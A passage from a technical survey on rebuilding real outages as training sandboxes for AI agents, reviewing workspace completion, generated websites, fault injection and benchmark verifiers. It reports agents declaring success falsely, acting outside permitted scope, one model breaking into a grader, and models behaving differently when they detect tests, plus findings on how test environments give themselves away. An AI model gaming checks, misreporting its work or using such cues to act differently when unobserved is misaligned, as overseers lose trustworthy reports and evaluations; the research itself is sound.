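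Suppose an agent read all of `settings.json` and the first 40 lines of `parser.py`, then edited the parser and created `export.py`. Replay restores the settings and those 40 lines as they were before the edit, and omits `export.py`. If the parser imports `units.py`, which the agent never opened, the completion agent writes a file that fits the import. The import implies that `units.py` existed, but the completion agent invents most of its contents.

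A trajectory contains much more than an outage report because it often includes the exact text of files. GitLab's documents give host names, a few settings and parts of some commands, but no complete configuration file. Replaying them would restore almost nothing, so the completion agent would have to write nearly everything that a builder couldn't install as ordinary software. Wu and colleagues found that even trajectories often show too little of the files to rebuild a project when they consist mostly of commands.

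Terminal-Universe suggests replaying sessions from the same workspace together to recover more than any single session can, and this suggestion does suit outages. GitLab's postmortem, live notes and follow-up tasks complement one another in the same way, provided that the builder first resolves their contradictions.

### How much the model supplied

The replayed terminal workspaces were nearly empty, partly because replay withholds the files that agents created.

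| Terminal workspaces | After replay | After completion |
|---|---|---|
| Mean number of files | 2.9 | 22.4 |
| Median number of files | 2 | 13 |
| Mean lines of source code | 43 | 503 |
| Median lines of source code | 0 | 316 |
| Judged sufficient for the task | 40.2% | 93.5% |

The model therefore supplied (22.4 − 2.9) / 22.4 ≈ 87% of the files in an average workspace, and about 91% of the source code. These shares include both details implied by the recording and details the model invented, and Wu and colleagues did not separate the two. The restored files may also contain additions, because the completion agent could finish any file that the recording had cut short.

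The rate of sufficient workspaces was 95.2% for one collection of terminal trajectories and 64.2% for the other. Among software projects it rose from 20.1% to 77.1%. The rejected workspaces lacked things such as source files, input data and deployment settings. Wu and colleagues note that completion can add common project files around the evidence but cannot recover project-specific details that the agent never saw. By the same logic, a model could write a typical PostgreSQL configuration for GitLab but could not determine the semaphore limit on db1.

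The researchers also inspected 30 completed workspaces by hand. They found no leaked solutions, although the sample is too small to rule out a leak rate of up to about 10%. Eight workspaces contained substantial files or code that the task did not need. Extra code does little harm in a programming exercise, but an agent investigating an outage treats everything on the machine as possible evidence. An invented log entry about an unrelated crash could mislead it. In one published example, the completion agent added runtime logs to a web project. In an outage sandbox, the running software should write its own logs wherever possible.

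### Training on the completed workspaces

Terminal-Universe measured the effect on training by having a strong model, Qwen3.7-Max, solve the recovered tasks, then training a smaller one, Qwen3.5-27B, to imitate its trajectories. Each training set had about 35,800 examples. Each trained model attempted Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of hard command-line tasks, six times.

| Training examples | Mean score |
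|---|---|
| None (the original Qwen3.5-27B) | 46.2% |
| The original agents' trajectories | 40.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Max in replayed workspaces | 48.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Max in completed workspaces | 52.9% |

Completion added 4.2 percentage points. If the reported spreads of 3.5 and 1.4 points are standard deviations, the standard error of this difference is √((3.5² + 1.4²) / 6) ≈ 1.5 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance in the testing. The 2.5-point gain from replay alone is only slightly larger than its standard error. These standard errors measure variation across repeated tests of the same trained models, not across repeated training runs.

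In the replayed workspaces, Qwen3.7-Max often restored missing files before starting the task, so part of each lesson was about repairing the workspace. That habit could be dangerous in an outage like GitLab's, where the damage was an almost empty data directory on db1. An agent used to treating missing files as a setup problem might create a new, empty database there and carry on.

The poor result from imitating the original trajectories is limited evidence for rebuilding because the comparison also changes the teacher. The original examples came from various other agents, whereas a stronger model produced the new ones. Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement to new demonstrations from a consistent teacher. Replayed workspaces, before a model had filled any gaps, accounted for 8.4 of the 12.6 points between 40.3% and 52.9%. Isolating the value of rebuilding would require running the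 original agents in the rebuilt workspaces and training on their new attempts.

Rebuilding the sandbox still has a practical advantage, because a stronger model needs one to attempt the task again. Outages usually leave no agent trajectory to imitate anyway.

Terminal-Universe also compared three ways of doubling a set of 17,558 examples based on newly written tasks. Adding new workspaces raised the score from 53.2% to 56.0%, while adding a second task to each workspace raised it to 53.8% and adding a second solution to each task raised it to 53.9%. These differences are small compared with the variation between test runs, but they suggest that twenty different outages would be more useful than twenty variants of one.

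### Sufficiency and accuracy

The judge checks only whether an agent could work on the task. It cannot compare the completed workspace with the original, which it does not have. A sandbox of GitLab's outage that runs the newest PostgreSQL 9.6 release would pass, and so would one that slows only the replay of the log, although neither reproduces the documented chain of events.

Several other choices in Terminal-Universe favour usable workspaces over faithful ones. Every workspace runs on Ubuntu 24.04, whatever system the original agent used. The judge evaluates the project's context but doesn't check whether the software builds. Qwen3.7-Max both completes and judges the workspaces, so it is likely to approve workspaces that fit its own assumptions about what a normal project contains.

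The benchmark has a similar limit, since it counts finished tasks and a model could score 4.2 points higher while being more reckless. The results show that invention on this scale can make a model better at terminal work. Nobody measured whether the model became more careful, for example by checking which machine it was on before deleting a directory, or whether it learned spurious cues from the invented files.

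Accuracy is measurable when a detailed record exists. Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Eval*, rebuilt the workspaces behind real users' requests to coding agents, also filling gaps by inference. They then repeated the recorded tool calls in order and had a model compare each new result with the old one on a scale from 0 to 1. The overall score is the average:

replay score = (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ) / n

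where mₜ is the agreement on call *t* and *n* is the number of calls compared. When calls disagreed, agents repaired the workspace and ran the sequence again. The mean score reached 0.9175, and human reviewers accepted 82.6% of the workspaces.

An average this high can hide a serious error. In a sequence of 40 calls, it would allow about three complete mismatches if all the others agreed perfectly, and one of those might be the call that mattered. The test also covers only the path the original agent took, so an agent that opens a different file may find something nobody has checked. Shi and colleagues excluded requests that depended on private data or on remote services they could not reproduce, and the same rule would exclude many outages. For GitLab, the published screen output would provide only a few calls to compare.

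*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) replaces the files with a language model that simulates the computer. The model uses a specification recovered from trajectories and keeps a record of the current state, so reading a deleted file produces an error. This takes less work to set up than two database servers, but every command's output is the model's prediction of how the software behaves. A replication lag reported this way has the same weakness as one printed by a script, because no database is replicating.

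### Defects in generated websites

When a model invents many details at once, some contradict each other. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, counted the contradictions and other faults in 500 websites that a language model had generated. The sites imitated shops, banks, schools, health services, government offices and social networks. Each had 15 to 30 pages, a database and a set of tasks for an agent.

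The sites looked plausible but had an average of 12.4 defects each, of four kinds:

- **Structural defects:** a link leads nowhere, or a necessary part of a page is missing.
- **Semantic defects:** a value makes no sense, such as a price of "TBD".
- **Consistency defects:** the same fact has different values in different places, such as a product that costs $49 in a list and $59 on its own page.
- **Feasibility defects:** a necessary step is missing or doesn't work, so no sequence of actions can complete the task.

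Only 48.6% of the tasks were feasible, meaning that a search program could find a sequence of actions that completed them. One impossible task was to buy a wireless mouse for under $30. The shop had no route to the cart, and the mouse cost $24.99 on one page and $34.99 on another. The "Add to cart" button changed the page but not the cart's contents. The verifier checked for an order marked as placed, but no button could mark an order that way. Every agent would have failed, and the training program would have treated each failure as the agent's mistake.

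Zhang and colleagues repaired the sites in a loop. A program used fixed rules to check links, data types and references to the database, while four GPT-4 agents looked for defects that required more interpretation. When one agent found a defect, others rechecked the parts it might affect. The system then made one repair at a time, starting with defects that caused others, and rechecked the surrounding pages. The average fell to 4.2 defects per site after three rounds and to 3.3 in the finished sites, where 94.8% of tasks were feasible. The fixed rules alone raised feasibility only to 53.2%, so most of the improvement depended on the language models.

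The same kind of search had guided the repairs and measured the result, which could have inflated the figure. The researchers therefore wrote a separate search program, which found 92.9% of a sample of tasks feasible. They also replayed 240 tasks by hand and could complete 91.7% of them.

They then used reinforcement learning on the generated sites to train a model with fewer than 10 million parameters, and tested it on three existing benchmarks.

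| Training sites and rewards | WebArena | WebShop | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired sites | 12.4% | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Repaired sites, reward for finishing | 14.7% | 37.2% | 48.5% |
| Repaired sites, reward for progress too | 18.6% | 43.8% | 55.4% |

The full method repairs sites and also rewards verified progress towards the goal. It beat unrepaired sites by 6.2, 14.2 and 16.5 points. Without the reward, the gains were 2.3, 7.6 and 9.6 points, and the 2.3-point gain, on WebArena, is within the margin of error. Repair therefore helped on at least two of the benchmarks, but it accounts for only part of the full method's gains.

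The number of defects is a poor guide to how much they harm training. When the researchers put individual defects back into repaired sites, semantic defects were the most common but usually did little damage. Feasibility defects were rarer but did the most damage. In another test, without the consistency check, the sites had 5.8 defects and the model completed 48.8% of tasks on new sites. Without the feasibility check, the sites had fewer defects, 4.9, but the model completed only 38.5% of tasks. With every check in place, it completed 58.7%.

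This ranking might not hold for supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, an impossible task produces misleading failures. In fine-tuning, a trainer who keeps only successful trajectories discards those failures, so an impossible task mainly wastes computing time. But a contradictory price or a dead link can remain in a successful trajectory, and the model can learn to imitate it.

### The same defects in an outage sandbox

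All four kinds could easily arise when a language model writes the parts of an outage that the report omits.

| Kind | Example in an outage sandbox | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | The shell history connects to `db3`, but no machine has that name | Look up every host, path and account mentioned in invented text |
| Semantic | A backup file has `YYYY-MM-DD` in its name instead of a date | Check formats and search for placeholders |
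| Consistency | The dashboard shows 4 GB of lag, but the servers' log positions differ by 200 MB | Query every source of the same number |
| Feasibility | The standby needs a new copy, but the replication password is nowhere to be found | Carry out the documented repair from the agent's account |

Running real software prevents many consistency defects but does little to prevent them in text that a model writes, such as old notes and shell history. A reference to `db3` might make the agent waste a few commands, or it might lead the agent to believe that a second standby exists and that deleting the data on `db2` is safe.

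Like the broken cart button, an invented backup script that prints "backup complete" but writes no file would give an agent false feedback. Zhang and colleagues found that such feedback can harm training. They normally checked every change to a site's database against rules for the action that caused it. When they removed this check, invalid changes rose from 2.8% to 14.3% and the trained model's success rate fell from 58.7% to 48.1%.

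Automatic repair can remove faults that are part of the outage being rebuilt, a risk that generated shops don't have. A checker would probably report GitLab's broken backup job, rejected alerts and empty bucket as defects, and a repair agent would then fix them. This would make the task easier and remove the best-documented part of the incident from the sandbox. The builder therefore has to give the checker a list of documented faults to ignore.

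The rule for settling contradictions must change too. In a generated shop, the repair agent copies the price in the database to every page, and any price is acceptable. In an outage sandbox, a value from the report should replace an invented one, even if the invented value appears in more places.

Generated terminal environments have similar problems. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) had a model review a public collection of about 15,000 environments. It found at least one problem in more than 60% of them, such as a weak verifier or instructions that did not match the task. That share is approximate because the model did not run the environments, and it missed some problems and reported others that did not exist. The researchers discarded the flagged environments, along with any that GPT-5.4 could not solve in two attempts.

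Training on the remaining 30% or less produced larger gains than training on the full set, by 106% on one benchmark and 30% on another, averaged over several models. Yao and colleagues also penalised agents for repeating themselves, so filtering may not explain all of the difference. Discarding most of a collection is practical when a model can generate thousands more, but a company with two dozen postmortems a year would usually do better to repair its sandboxes than discard them.

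### Building environments from forum questions

*SETA* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is closer to outage reports in one respect, because it starts from written sources: questions and accepted answers from programming forums, data-analysis notebooks, and a collection of shell commands with descriptions. A language model receives a short prompt on how to read each type of source. It then follows a shared prompt to write a specification and fill in whatever is missing, including the machine's setup, the possible failures and the tests. Adding outage reports would require one more source prompt and a change to the shared prompt so that the model distinguishes documented faults from invented ones.

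One environment began with a beginner's question on Stack Overflow about turning the text "Mon Mar 14 16:02:37 GMT 2011" into a date in Java. The finished task is to repair a program that should count events per month but crashes. One bug is a date format that doesn't match the data. The other comes from a related question and concerns the fact that Java numbers January as 0. The language model invented the event log, the monthly report and the crashing program around these two facts. The invention is harmless here because nobody expects the environment to match the beginner's computer.

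A second agent turns the specification into a container, instructions, a solution and tests. Shen and colleagues accept the environment only if a no-op run passes none of the tests and an oracle run passes all. These runs show that there is something to fix and that the solution fixes it, but they don't detect any assumption that the solution and the tests share.

In one example, the task was to write a report that counted the successfully archived projects. The tests required the exact label `archived_successfully`, which was not in the instructions. The oracle run passed because the same agent had written the solution and the tests. All five attempts by another model used `successfully_archived` and failed. Asking the agent to review the instructions for ambiguity did not help, because it took its own conventions for granted.

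Shen and colleagues therefore gave a separate agent the instructions, the tests and the logs of failed attempts. This agent had no memory of building the environment and reviewed only tasks that every attempt had failed. It found design flaws in 94 of them, about 2% of the total, which the researchers discarded. This review would miss a hidden assumption that some attempts happen to satisfy.

The published files for the Java task seem to contain a smaller error of the same sort. The instructions give the file's path as `environment/EventProcessor.java`, but the container's setup puts the file in `/home/ubuntu/project/`. The solution uses the second location, so the wrong path in the instructions would not affect an oracle run. An agent would soon find the file, but in an outage sandbox a wrong path could point to another server's data.

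The method produced 4,567 environments, including 1,312 made by changing the difficulty or subject of earlier ones. After reinforcement learning on 560 of them, the small model Qwen3-8B improved from 3.1% to 10.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from 40% to 43%, with a reported uncertainty of 2.5 points.

*CLI-Gym* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) left far less to invent. The team installed 29 open-source projects that passed their own tests, then had an agent break them, which produced 1,655 repair tasks. These tasks put an invented fault in real software, whereas a good outage report documents the fault but omits most of the surrounding system.

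## Injecting a known fault into a working application, as Incident-Arena does

In fault injection, a builder takes a working application and deliberately breaks it in a way that outage reports describe, rather than building a broken system from prose. As in CLI-Gym, the application already exists, so a language model has little to invent. The builder also knows the cause of the failure, having introduced it, and can write down the exact repair.

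### Preparing a healthy application

Fu and colleagues built Incident-Arena's 20 tasks on three applications. Saleor, which runs online shops, and ERPNext, which helps companies manage orders, stock and accounts, are open-source products in real use. The third is a chat service similar to Slack that the team wrote itself. It has 35 separately running components and hosts 13 of the tasks. When choosing open-source applications, the researchers looked for stored data, background jobs, caches, queues and logins, because faults in one of these tend to show up in another. They also kept each application at one version of its code so later updates could not change the tasks.

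Open-source code rarely includes everything a production service needs, so Incident-Arena added database contents, network settings, monitoring and programs that generate traffic. The team then ran each application while it was healthy and recorded its response times, error rate and share of requests served properly. These measurements became the limits for a successful repair. The team took them once per application, before any agent tried a task, so it could not adjust the limits to suit the results. This calibration would also help with GitLab's outage, because GitLab published no normal response time for its database, but a builder can measure the sandbox's own before breaking anything.

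### Planting the fault and setting permissions

Incident-Arena's faults go into one of three places.

| Place | What the builder changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | A setting, before the application starts | Too few database connections for the chat service |
| Image | A small piece of code in the packaged application | A lock that the message-ordering service fails to release |
| Running state | The live system, sometimes while the agent is working | A database that stops accepting writes |

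In 15 of the 20 tasks, the symptoms emerge only under load, so the traffic has to run throughout.

The agent works from its own container and can read metrics and logs but not alter them. Depending on the task, it may have only a few repair commands, a limited shell on selected components, or the source code of one service and the means to rebuild it. The repair for a given code fault therefore depends on the agent's access, because an agent that cannot edit the code has to work around the fault.

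Tight permissions suit a test of repair skill, but they can remove the hazard from a reconstruction of an outage like PocketOS's, where the token allowed far too much. Incident-Arena leaves some room for error because agents can change settings that the task does not permit them to touch. The verifier checks for such changes afterwards.

### A verifier with two gates

Incident-Arena's verifier applies two tests after the agent finishes. The outcome gate keeps traffic running for three minutes and checks that response times, errors and served requests stay within healthy limits. The safety gate restarts the affected service or repeats the fault's trigger, and checks that the repair is still in place. It also confirms that protected data is intact and that the agent made no changes outside the permitted scope. An agent that clears the alarm by emptying a queue or turning off traffic fails the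 task.

Repeating the trigger is especially useful for failures that continue after the trigger ends. Restarting an overloaded service can clear its queue and bring response times back to normal. But if the agent hasn't changed the retry settings, the next surge can cause the same failure.

Of the 3,000 trials, 1,139 passed both gates, 625 failed both, and 1,236 passed one but not the other. A verifier with only one of the gates would have accepted at least 246 unsound repairs. The researchers also tested whether an agent's confident report could lead the verifier to pass a failed repair. They altered one task so that an outside process restored the fault about once a second, which made a lasting repair impossible. The agent reported success in 11 of 17 trials because a test write had happened to work between two restorations, but the outcome gate failed all 11.

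### Oracle and no-op runs in practice

Fu and colleagues accepted a task only if a script with the known correct fix passed and an agent that did nothing failed. They repeated both runs during the main experiment to catch any task that had changed since. All 20 runs of the script passed, and all 20 runs of the do-nothing agent failed.

These runs can miss an unfair task, as with the hidden label in SETA. An earlier version of Incident-Arena left out required submission criteria, and Claude Opus 5 broke into the grader instead of completing the task. The researchers also had other agents look for flaws and try to cheat.

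The no-op rule excludes outages in which waiting is the right response. For example, if the spam in GitLab's outage has already stopped and the primary still has the log files, the standby catches up by itself, so the rule would exclude that version. But the builder needs that version to keep replication lag from becoming a spurious cue.

Neither run includes a mistake, so for GitLab's outage a builder should add a scripted run that empties the primary, restores it from the six-hour-old copy and leaves both servers working. If the verifier passes that run, it is checking service health but not data loss.

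### Where agents fail

Fu and colleagues tested ten models at every available level of reasoning effort, with three trials per task at each level. Overall, 38% of trials passed. The best configuration was GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest level. The abstract gives its pass rate as 64.3%, but the detailed results show 36 passes in 60 trials, or 60%. The abstract may exclude four trials, since 36 out of 56 is 64.3%.

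The failures fall into overlapping classes:

| What went wrong | Failures |
|---|---|
| The planted fault, or the damage it had done, remained | 809 |
| The repair did not survive a restart or the next trigger | 782 |
| The agent declared success while the service was still outside its limits | 756 |
| The agent changed something outside the permitted scope | 448 |
| The agent ran out of time or steps | 317 |

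The classification covers 1,948 failures, 87 more than the pass rates imply, so these counts are approximate.

Agents took every action in the reference solution in 1,638 trials, but 672 of those trials still failed. In about half of these failures, the agent stopped before the service had recovered, for example while a backlog was still clearing. In most of the others, it failed a safety check, often after making further changes to a system it had already repaired. Someone who selected training trajectories by checking for the correct commands would keep all 672 failures as good examples.

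More reasoning raised the pass rate only slightly. Among the eight models with five effort settings, it rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the cost more than doubled.

### Noise and combined faults

In a sandbox with only one fault, an agent learns that any abnormality is probably the cause. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by adding unrelated disturbances. The benchmark has 90 problems on live systems, with faults ranging from wrong settings to failing disks. In the noisy runs, the framework injects two random two-minute disturbances every five minutes, such as a restarting component or a few dropped requests.

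The noise mainly affected diagnosis. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, identified the cause in 72.6% of runs without noise and 62.6% with it, while its repair rate stayed at about 76%. The agents tended to pursue the first plausible abnormality they found. Some found evidence of the real fault but dismissed it because it did not fit the disturbance they were investigating. The evening of GitLab's outage had similar distractions, including a spam attack and an account removal, so a sandbox without them would make the investigation too easy.

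SREGym also includes problems in which faults occur together. In one problem, a wrong scheduling setting stops a monitoring component while a wrong network port breaks user requests, and the agent has to recognise which matters more. Another combines a 50-millisecond connection timeout, 30 retries and 3,000 requests per second with a brief shortage of processor time to create a retry failure. No agent identified both interacting causes in any of the metastable problems.

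Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired the fault in 28.2% of noise-free runs on 13 problems with types of failure unique to SREGym, compared with 60.8% on problems from older benchmarks. The lower figure is rough because it comes from only 39 runs, and the rate was higher with noise. The models are also older than those in Incident-Arena.

Clark and colleagues recommend injecting defects instead of symptoms. If a testing tool drops network packets, the only complete repair is to stop the tool, and an agent learns nothing about a real outage from doing that. A wrong port number is a defect the agent can find and correct.

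An agent can repair even a real defect without diagnosing it correctly. When the diagnosis was wrong, the repair still worked in 22% to 62% of cases, depending on the agent and the noise. SREGym scores diagnosis separately, so a trainer could discard repairs that followed a wrong diagnosis.

### What a frozen snapshot loses

Traffic and automatic retries can make the same live fault mild in one run and severe in the next, so two agents tested separately may face different failures. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) solves this by injecting each fault into a live cluster, confirming its effects and saving the results of 12 diagnostic tools. Agents then investigate by querying the saved results. The November 2026 version has 754 cases covering 57 types of fault.

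Snapshots also use far fewer computing resources. An average case takes up less than 10 MB, whereas each Incident-Arena trial occupied a virtual machine with eight processors and 32 GB of memory for up to an hour. Because all agents see the same evidence, Wang and colleagues can also check whether each one looked at enough of it. On the smaller of two applications, GPT-5 gave a correct diagnosis without complete evidence in 33.1% of cases.

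An agent can only inspect a snapshot, so its trajectory would contain a diagnosis but no decision with consequences. That is a drawback when the lesson is about an irreversible action. A snapshot of GitLab's servers could include the host names and directory listings, and it could show whether an agent checks which machine it is on. But the agent could not delete the directory or move it aside. It also could not wait ten minutes and see pg_basebackup begin to copy, because no time passes in a snapshot.

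If an agent makes a query whose result wasn't saved, Cloud-OpsBench returns an error or an empty result. On a real server, an empty directory is evidence that data is missing, so an agent could draw a dangerous conclusion from a gap in the recording.

A builder can make attempts largely repeatable, while still letting the agent's actions have real effects, by saving the system's starting state and launching a live copy for each attempt. *DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this with PostgreSQL. It restores a saved database, checks that the scenario is set up correctly, then lets the agent read and change the running system. The agent can really delete data, but the next run starts again from the saved database.

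The DBA-Bench results suggest that safe database repair is still hard for agents. Across 848 automated runs, 19.6% achieved the required outcome but only 12.4% did so safely. The best automated system passed safely in 17.9% of 106 scenarios, compared with 93.4% for human database administrators. These figures date from July 2026, and stronger models have appeared since. The benchmark has apparently also grown, to 241 cases on PostgreSQL and a second database, TiDB, according to a November paper.

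### From a described fault to an injected one

Injection still needs someone to turn a description into a change that breaks the system. Cotroneo and Liguori (2024), in *Neural Fault Injection*, proposed giving this job to a language model, with a human tester correcting its attempts. They reported no experiments, and the generated code in their example doesn't match the request. The tester asks for a database timeout that causes an unhandled exception (an error the program doesn't catch), but the code catches the error and prints a message. A comment in the code still describes the exception as unhandled, so a builder who read only the comment would think the code produced the requested fault.

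Running the fault catches some of these mistakes. For Cloud-OpsBench, a model extracted fault descriptions from documentation, developer forums and research papers, then wrote plans for injecting them. Another agent checked whether the intended condition was active and had the expected effects, because Kubernetes can hide a fault. For example, barring new work from one server may do nothing if Kubernetes moves the work to another. The system could revise a failed plan up to three times, and it rejected 46 of 800 plans.

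The closest work to rebuilding outages in bulk uses internal records. For *DiagDBench*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2026) started with 1,086 records of database problems that users had reported to a company's administrators. Each record included the symptoms, the diagnostic evidence and a summary of the investigation, so it held more information than most public reports. A language model used each record to write a user's complaint, a set of queries and a script to inject the fault. A program then ran the queries before and after the injection and compared the results.

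Together with cases based on manuals, the method produced 8,836 candidates. The researchers kept the 7,394 in which the injection substantially changed performance. That test doesn't show whether the change matches the complaint. In one mismatch, the complaint mentioned table corruption or duplicate-key errors, but the script only removed indexes and held locks. Other complaints described users unable to log in when queries were only slow, or a full disk when there was plenty of space.

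An experienced administrator reviewed 600 difficult cases, and 454 remained after corrections. The other 6,940 of the 7,394 cases became training data, nearly all of them without this review, so nobody knows how many contain such mismatches. If enough of them do, a model could learn the spurious habit of looking for locks whenever a user reports corruption. The performance test would also reject a sandbox that began just before GitLab's second deletion, when the site was still running normally and the next command would do the damage.

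Language models may also change more than the builder intended. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compared two code-writing models with ProFIPy, a tool that makes fixed edits such as removing a function call. The researchers injected 122 faults, one at a time, into OpenStack, open-source software for running a cloud. In the 37 functions that all three injectors altered, one model's faults caused visible failures in 18 runs, the other's in 22, and ProFIPy's in 19.

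On 20 shared functions in OpenStack's compute service, the models' faults crashed the service in six and five runs, while ProFIPy's crashed it in one. ProFIPy caused seven silent failures, in which an operation reported success but left something unusable, while the models caused two and four. The samples are too small to establish a general difference in the kinds of failure. De Rosa and colleagues suggest that the models made broader edits, often across several statements, although they had been asked for a single fault. The researchers' checks confirmed that the code was valid Python, but not that it contained only one change.

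The same freedom lets a model produce faults that no fixed rule covers. One model rewrote an error handler so that a disk appeared to be attached when it wasn't. The researchers recommend using models to discover such faults, then reducing the useful ones to small, reviewed edits that anyone can repeat. They gave the models the same instruction every time, without describing a particular fault, so the experiment doesn't measure how faithfully a model would follow an outage report. But a broad edit could easily spoil a sandbox of GitLab's backups by turning a failure that nobody noticed into an obvious crash.

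### The loose link to a documented outage

An injected fault is real, and the builder can check both the damage and the repair. But it is less closely connected to any one outage. Incident-Arena chooses faults partly to expose weaknesses in current models, and DiagDBench puts its faults into standard test databases instead of the company's own. An agent that does well has learned to repair a kind of fault, but may never have faced the circumstances that made a particular outage dangerous.

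If a builder set another application's PostgreSQL 9.6 database to allow 8,000 connections on a machine with the right semaphore limit, it would fail to start for the same reason GitLab's failed to restart. But the sandbox would lack the stuck copying tool and the second server that the agent could confuse with the first. Adding those conditions in the right order would mean rebuilding the outage from the report.

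The PocketOS incident had almost no fault to inject. The database was working until Railway's API deleted the volume as requested. A builder can add an overly powerful token and a delete command that takes effect immediately to a healthy system. But with no broken service to restore, the builder has to judge the agent by what it leaves alone.

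## Signs that tell an agent a sandbox is artificial

An agent may find the tool that was used to inject a fault. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) is a benchmark of 59 recorded failures of Kubernetes systems. An agent searches the saved alerts, logs and settings through a shell, then lists the components it considers root causes. Some models lost points for listing fault-injection components, such as the controller of Chaos Mesh, a tool for breaking Kubernetes systems on purpose.

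An attempt scores zero if the list omits any true root cause. Otherwise the score is the share of listed components that are correct:

score = true root causes listed / all components listed

If there is one true cause, an agent that lists only that cause scores 1. Also listing the controller cuts the score to 1/2, and listing two symptoms as well cuts it to 1/4. The final score is the average over three attempts at each task.

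At launch, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 46% and Qwen3.7 Max with 42%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 30%, although it investigated for an average of 83 turns, compared with 31 for GPT-5.5. Artificial Analysis and IBM explain that models that investigate for too long tend to find the injector or unrelated symptoms and report them. These scores are from May, and much stronger models have come out since.

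### A true cause in the sandbox, a false one in the outage

If Chaos Mesh is cutting the connection between two services, an agent that names it as the cause is right about the sandbox, because removing its rule restores the connection. But in the kind of outage the task represents, a failed switch or a bad setting would have cut the connection, and there would have been no fault-injection controller. The answer key describes that outage, even though all the agent's evidence comes from the sandbox.

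Using this score as a reward would teach a model to ignore a program it had correctly identified as the source of the trouble. That habit could be harmful at a company that runs such tools in production to test its own systems, because the controller may really be the cause there.

Removing the injector is better than penalising agents for seeing it. A wrong port number, the kind of defect that Clark and colleagues recommend, needs no tool once it is in place. Other faults, such as the slow connection that stops GitLab's standby from catching up, need a mechanism that keeps running. If the builder limits the bandwidth on db1, the agent can find the rule in that machine's network settings. The builder can avoid this by setting the limit on a separate router that the agent can't log in to, so that the agent sees only a slow network.

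Names can also reveal that a sandbox is artificial. In one public ITBench-AA task, the root cause is a network policy named `frontend-block-all-ports`, in a part of the cluster named `otel-demo`. An agent can practically read the answer from the policy's name, and `otel-demo` suggests a demonstration.

### How well models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model with this ability may behave better in a test because someone is watching, or worse because nothing it breaks is real.

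Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) write in *EvalDetectBench* that Needham and colleagues built the first benchmark dedicated to whether models can tell tests from real use, in 2025. Needham and colleagues showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The best results were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

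Li and colleagues used 746 transcripts, including newer tests, and chose the questions separately for each model. Their 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies outscored its predecessors. The transcripts differ from those of 2025, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. The question itself prompts a model to consider the issue, so Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what a model would detect unprompted.

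Models do ask, unprompted, whether their environment is simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which followed a security incident at the UK AI Security Institute, tested models in simulated environments. Most models, in a majority of their runs, considered whether services such as GitHub were simulated. Every model except GPT-6 Astra said the services were real more often than it said they were simulated.

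Material from real use seems to reduce suspicion considerably. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), OpenAI researchers replayed the openings of real conversations and had a model continue them. Signs of test awareness in GPT-5.2 were within 2.6 times the production rate, compared with roughly 100 to 1,000 times that rate in traditional alignment tests.

### What changes when the signs go

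Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried to remove signs of artificiality from tests in which one model invents the environment for another. Before each step, a copy of the tested model criticised several drafts and picked the one most like real use. The researchers then showed the tested model a finished test next to a real conversation and asked which looked more realistic; a perfect imitation would be chosen half the time.

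| Tested model | Tests judged more realistic, before | After | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

The models also voiced less suspicion, although GPT-5.5 had voiced very little to begin with. But the rewriting made the scenarios subtler and longer, so removing signs was not the only cause of the change in behaviour. Sonnet 4.6 had refused obviously harmful requests but went along with harm embedded in routine work. GPT-5.5 had taken drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, in situations that the rewritten tests no longer created.

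Rewriting also made the tests follow their instructions less closely. The GPT-5.5 tests' score on this measure fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model asked to make GitLab's sandbox more believable would therefore need a list of documented faults to leave alone, as an automatic checker does.

In another trial, Ahlqvist and colleagues started tests with the first messages from 50 real coding sessions and sometimes ran the model inside its usual coding tool. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 still picked the real session more than 80% of the time when either technique was used alone, so an ordinary task was not enough to make the surroundings convincing.

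*Value Leakage* (2026) provides cleaner evidence that awareness of being evaluated can change behaviour, because the researchers kept the task the same and added a sentence telling models that the prompt was part of an evaluation of their behaviour. This greatly reduced the measured bias in almost all the models. However, an explicit announcement is a much stronger signal than a suspicious log file.

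*SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots. In hazardous episodes, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely 24% of the time when its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and 39% of the time when it didn't. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, because an obvious hazard could prompt both suspicion and care. Nor does suspicion always make a model more careful. In one episode, a model reasoned that refusing might be the "correct" behaviour in a simulated test, then carried out the instruction anyway.

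Suspecting a test can also make an agent more willing to go beyond its permitted scope. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) describes a rebuilt version of a real incident. In the rebuild, the model GLM 5.2 concluded that the task was built to test its capabilities, then tried solutions outside the permitted scope. Among other things, it remarked on a broken proxy, a program that should have passed on its requests. OpenAI's agents had also recognised a test environment during the original incident, so removing every sign of a test from the rebuild would have made it less accurate.

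### Cleaning the instructions

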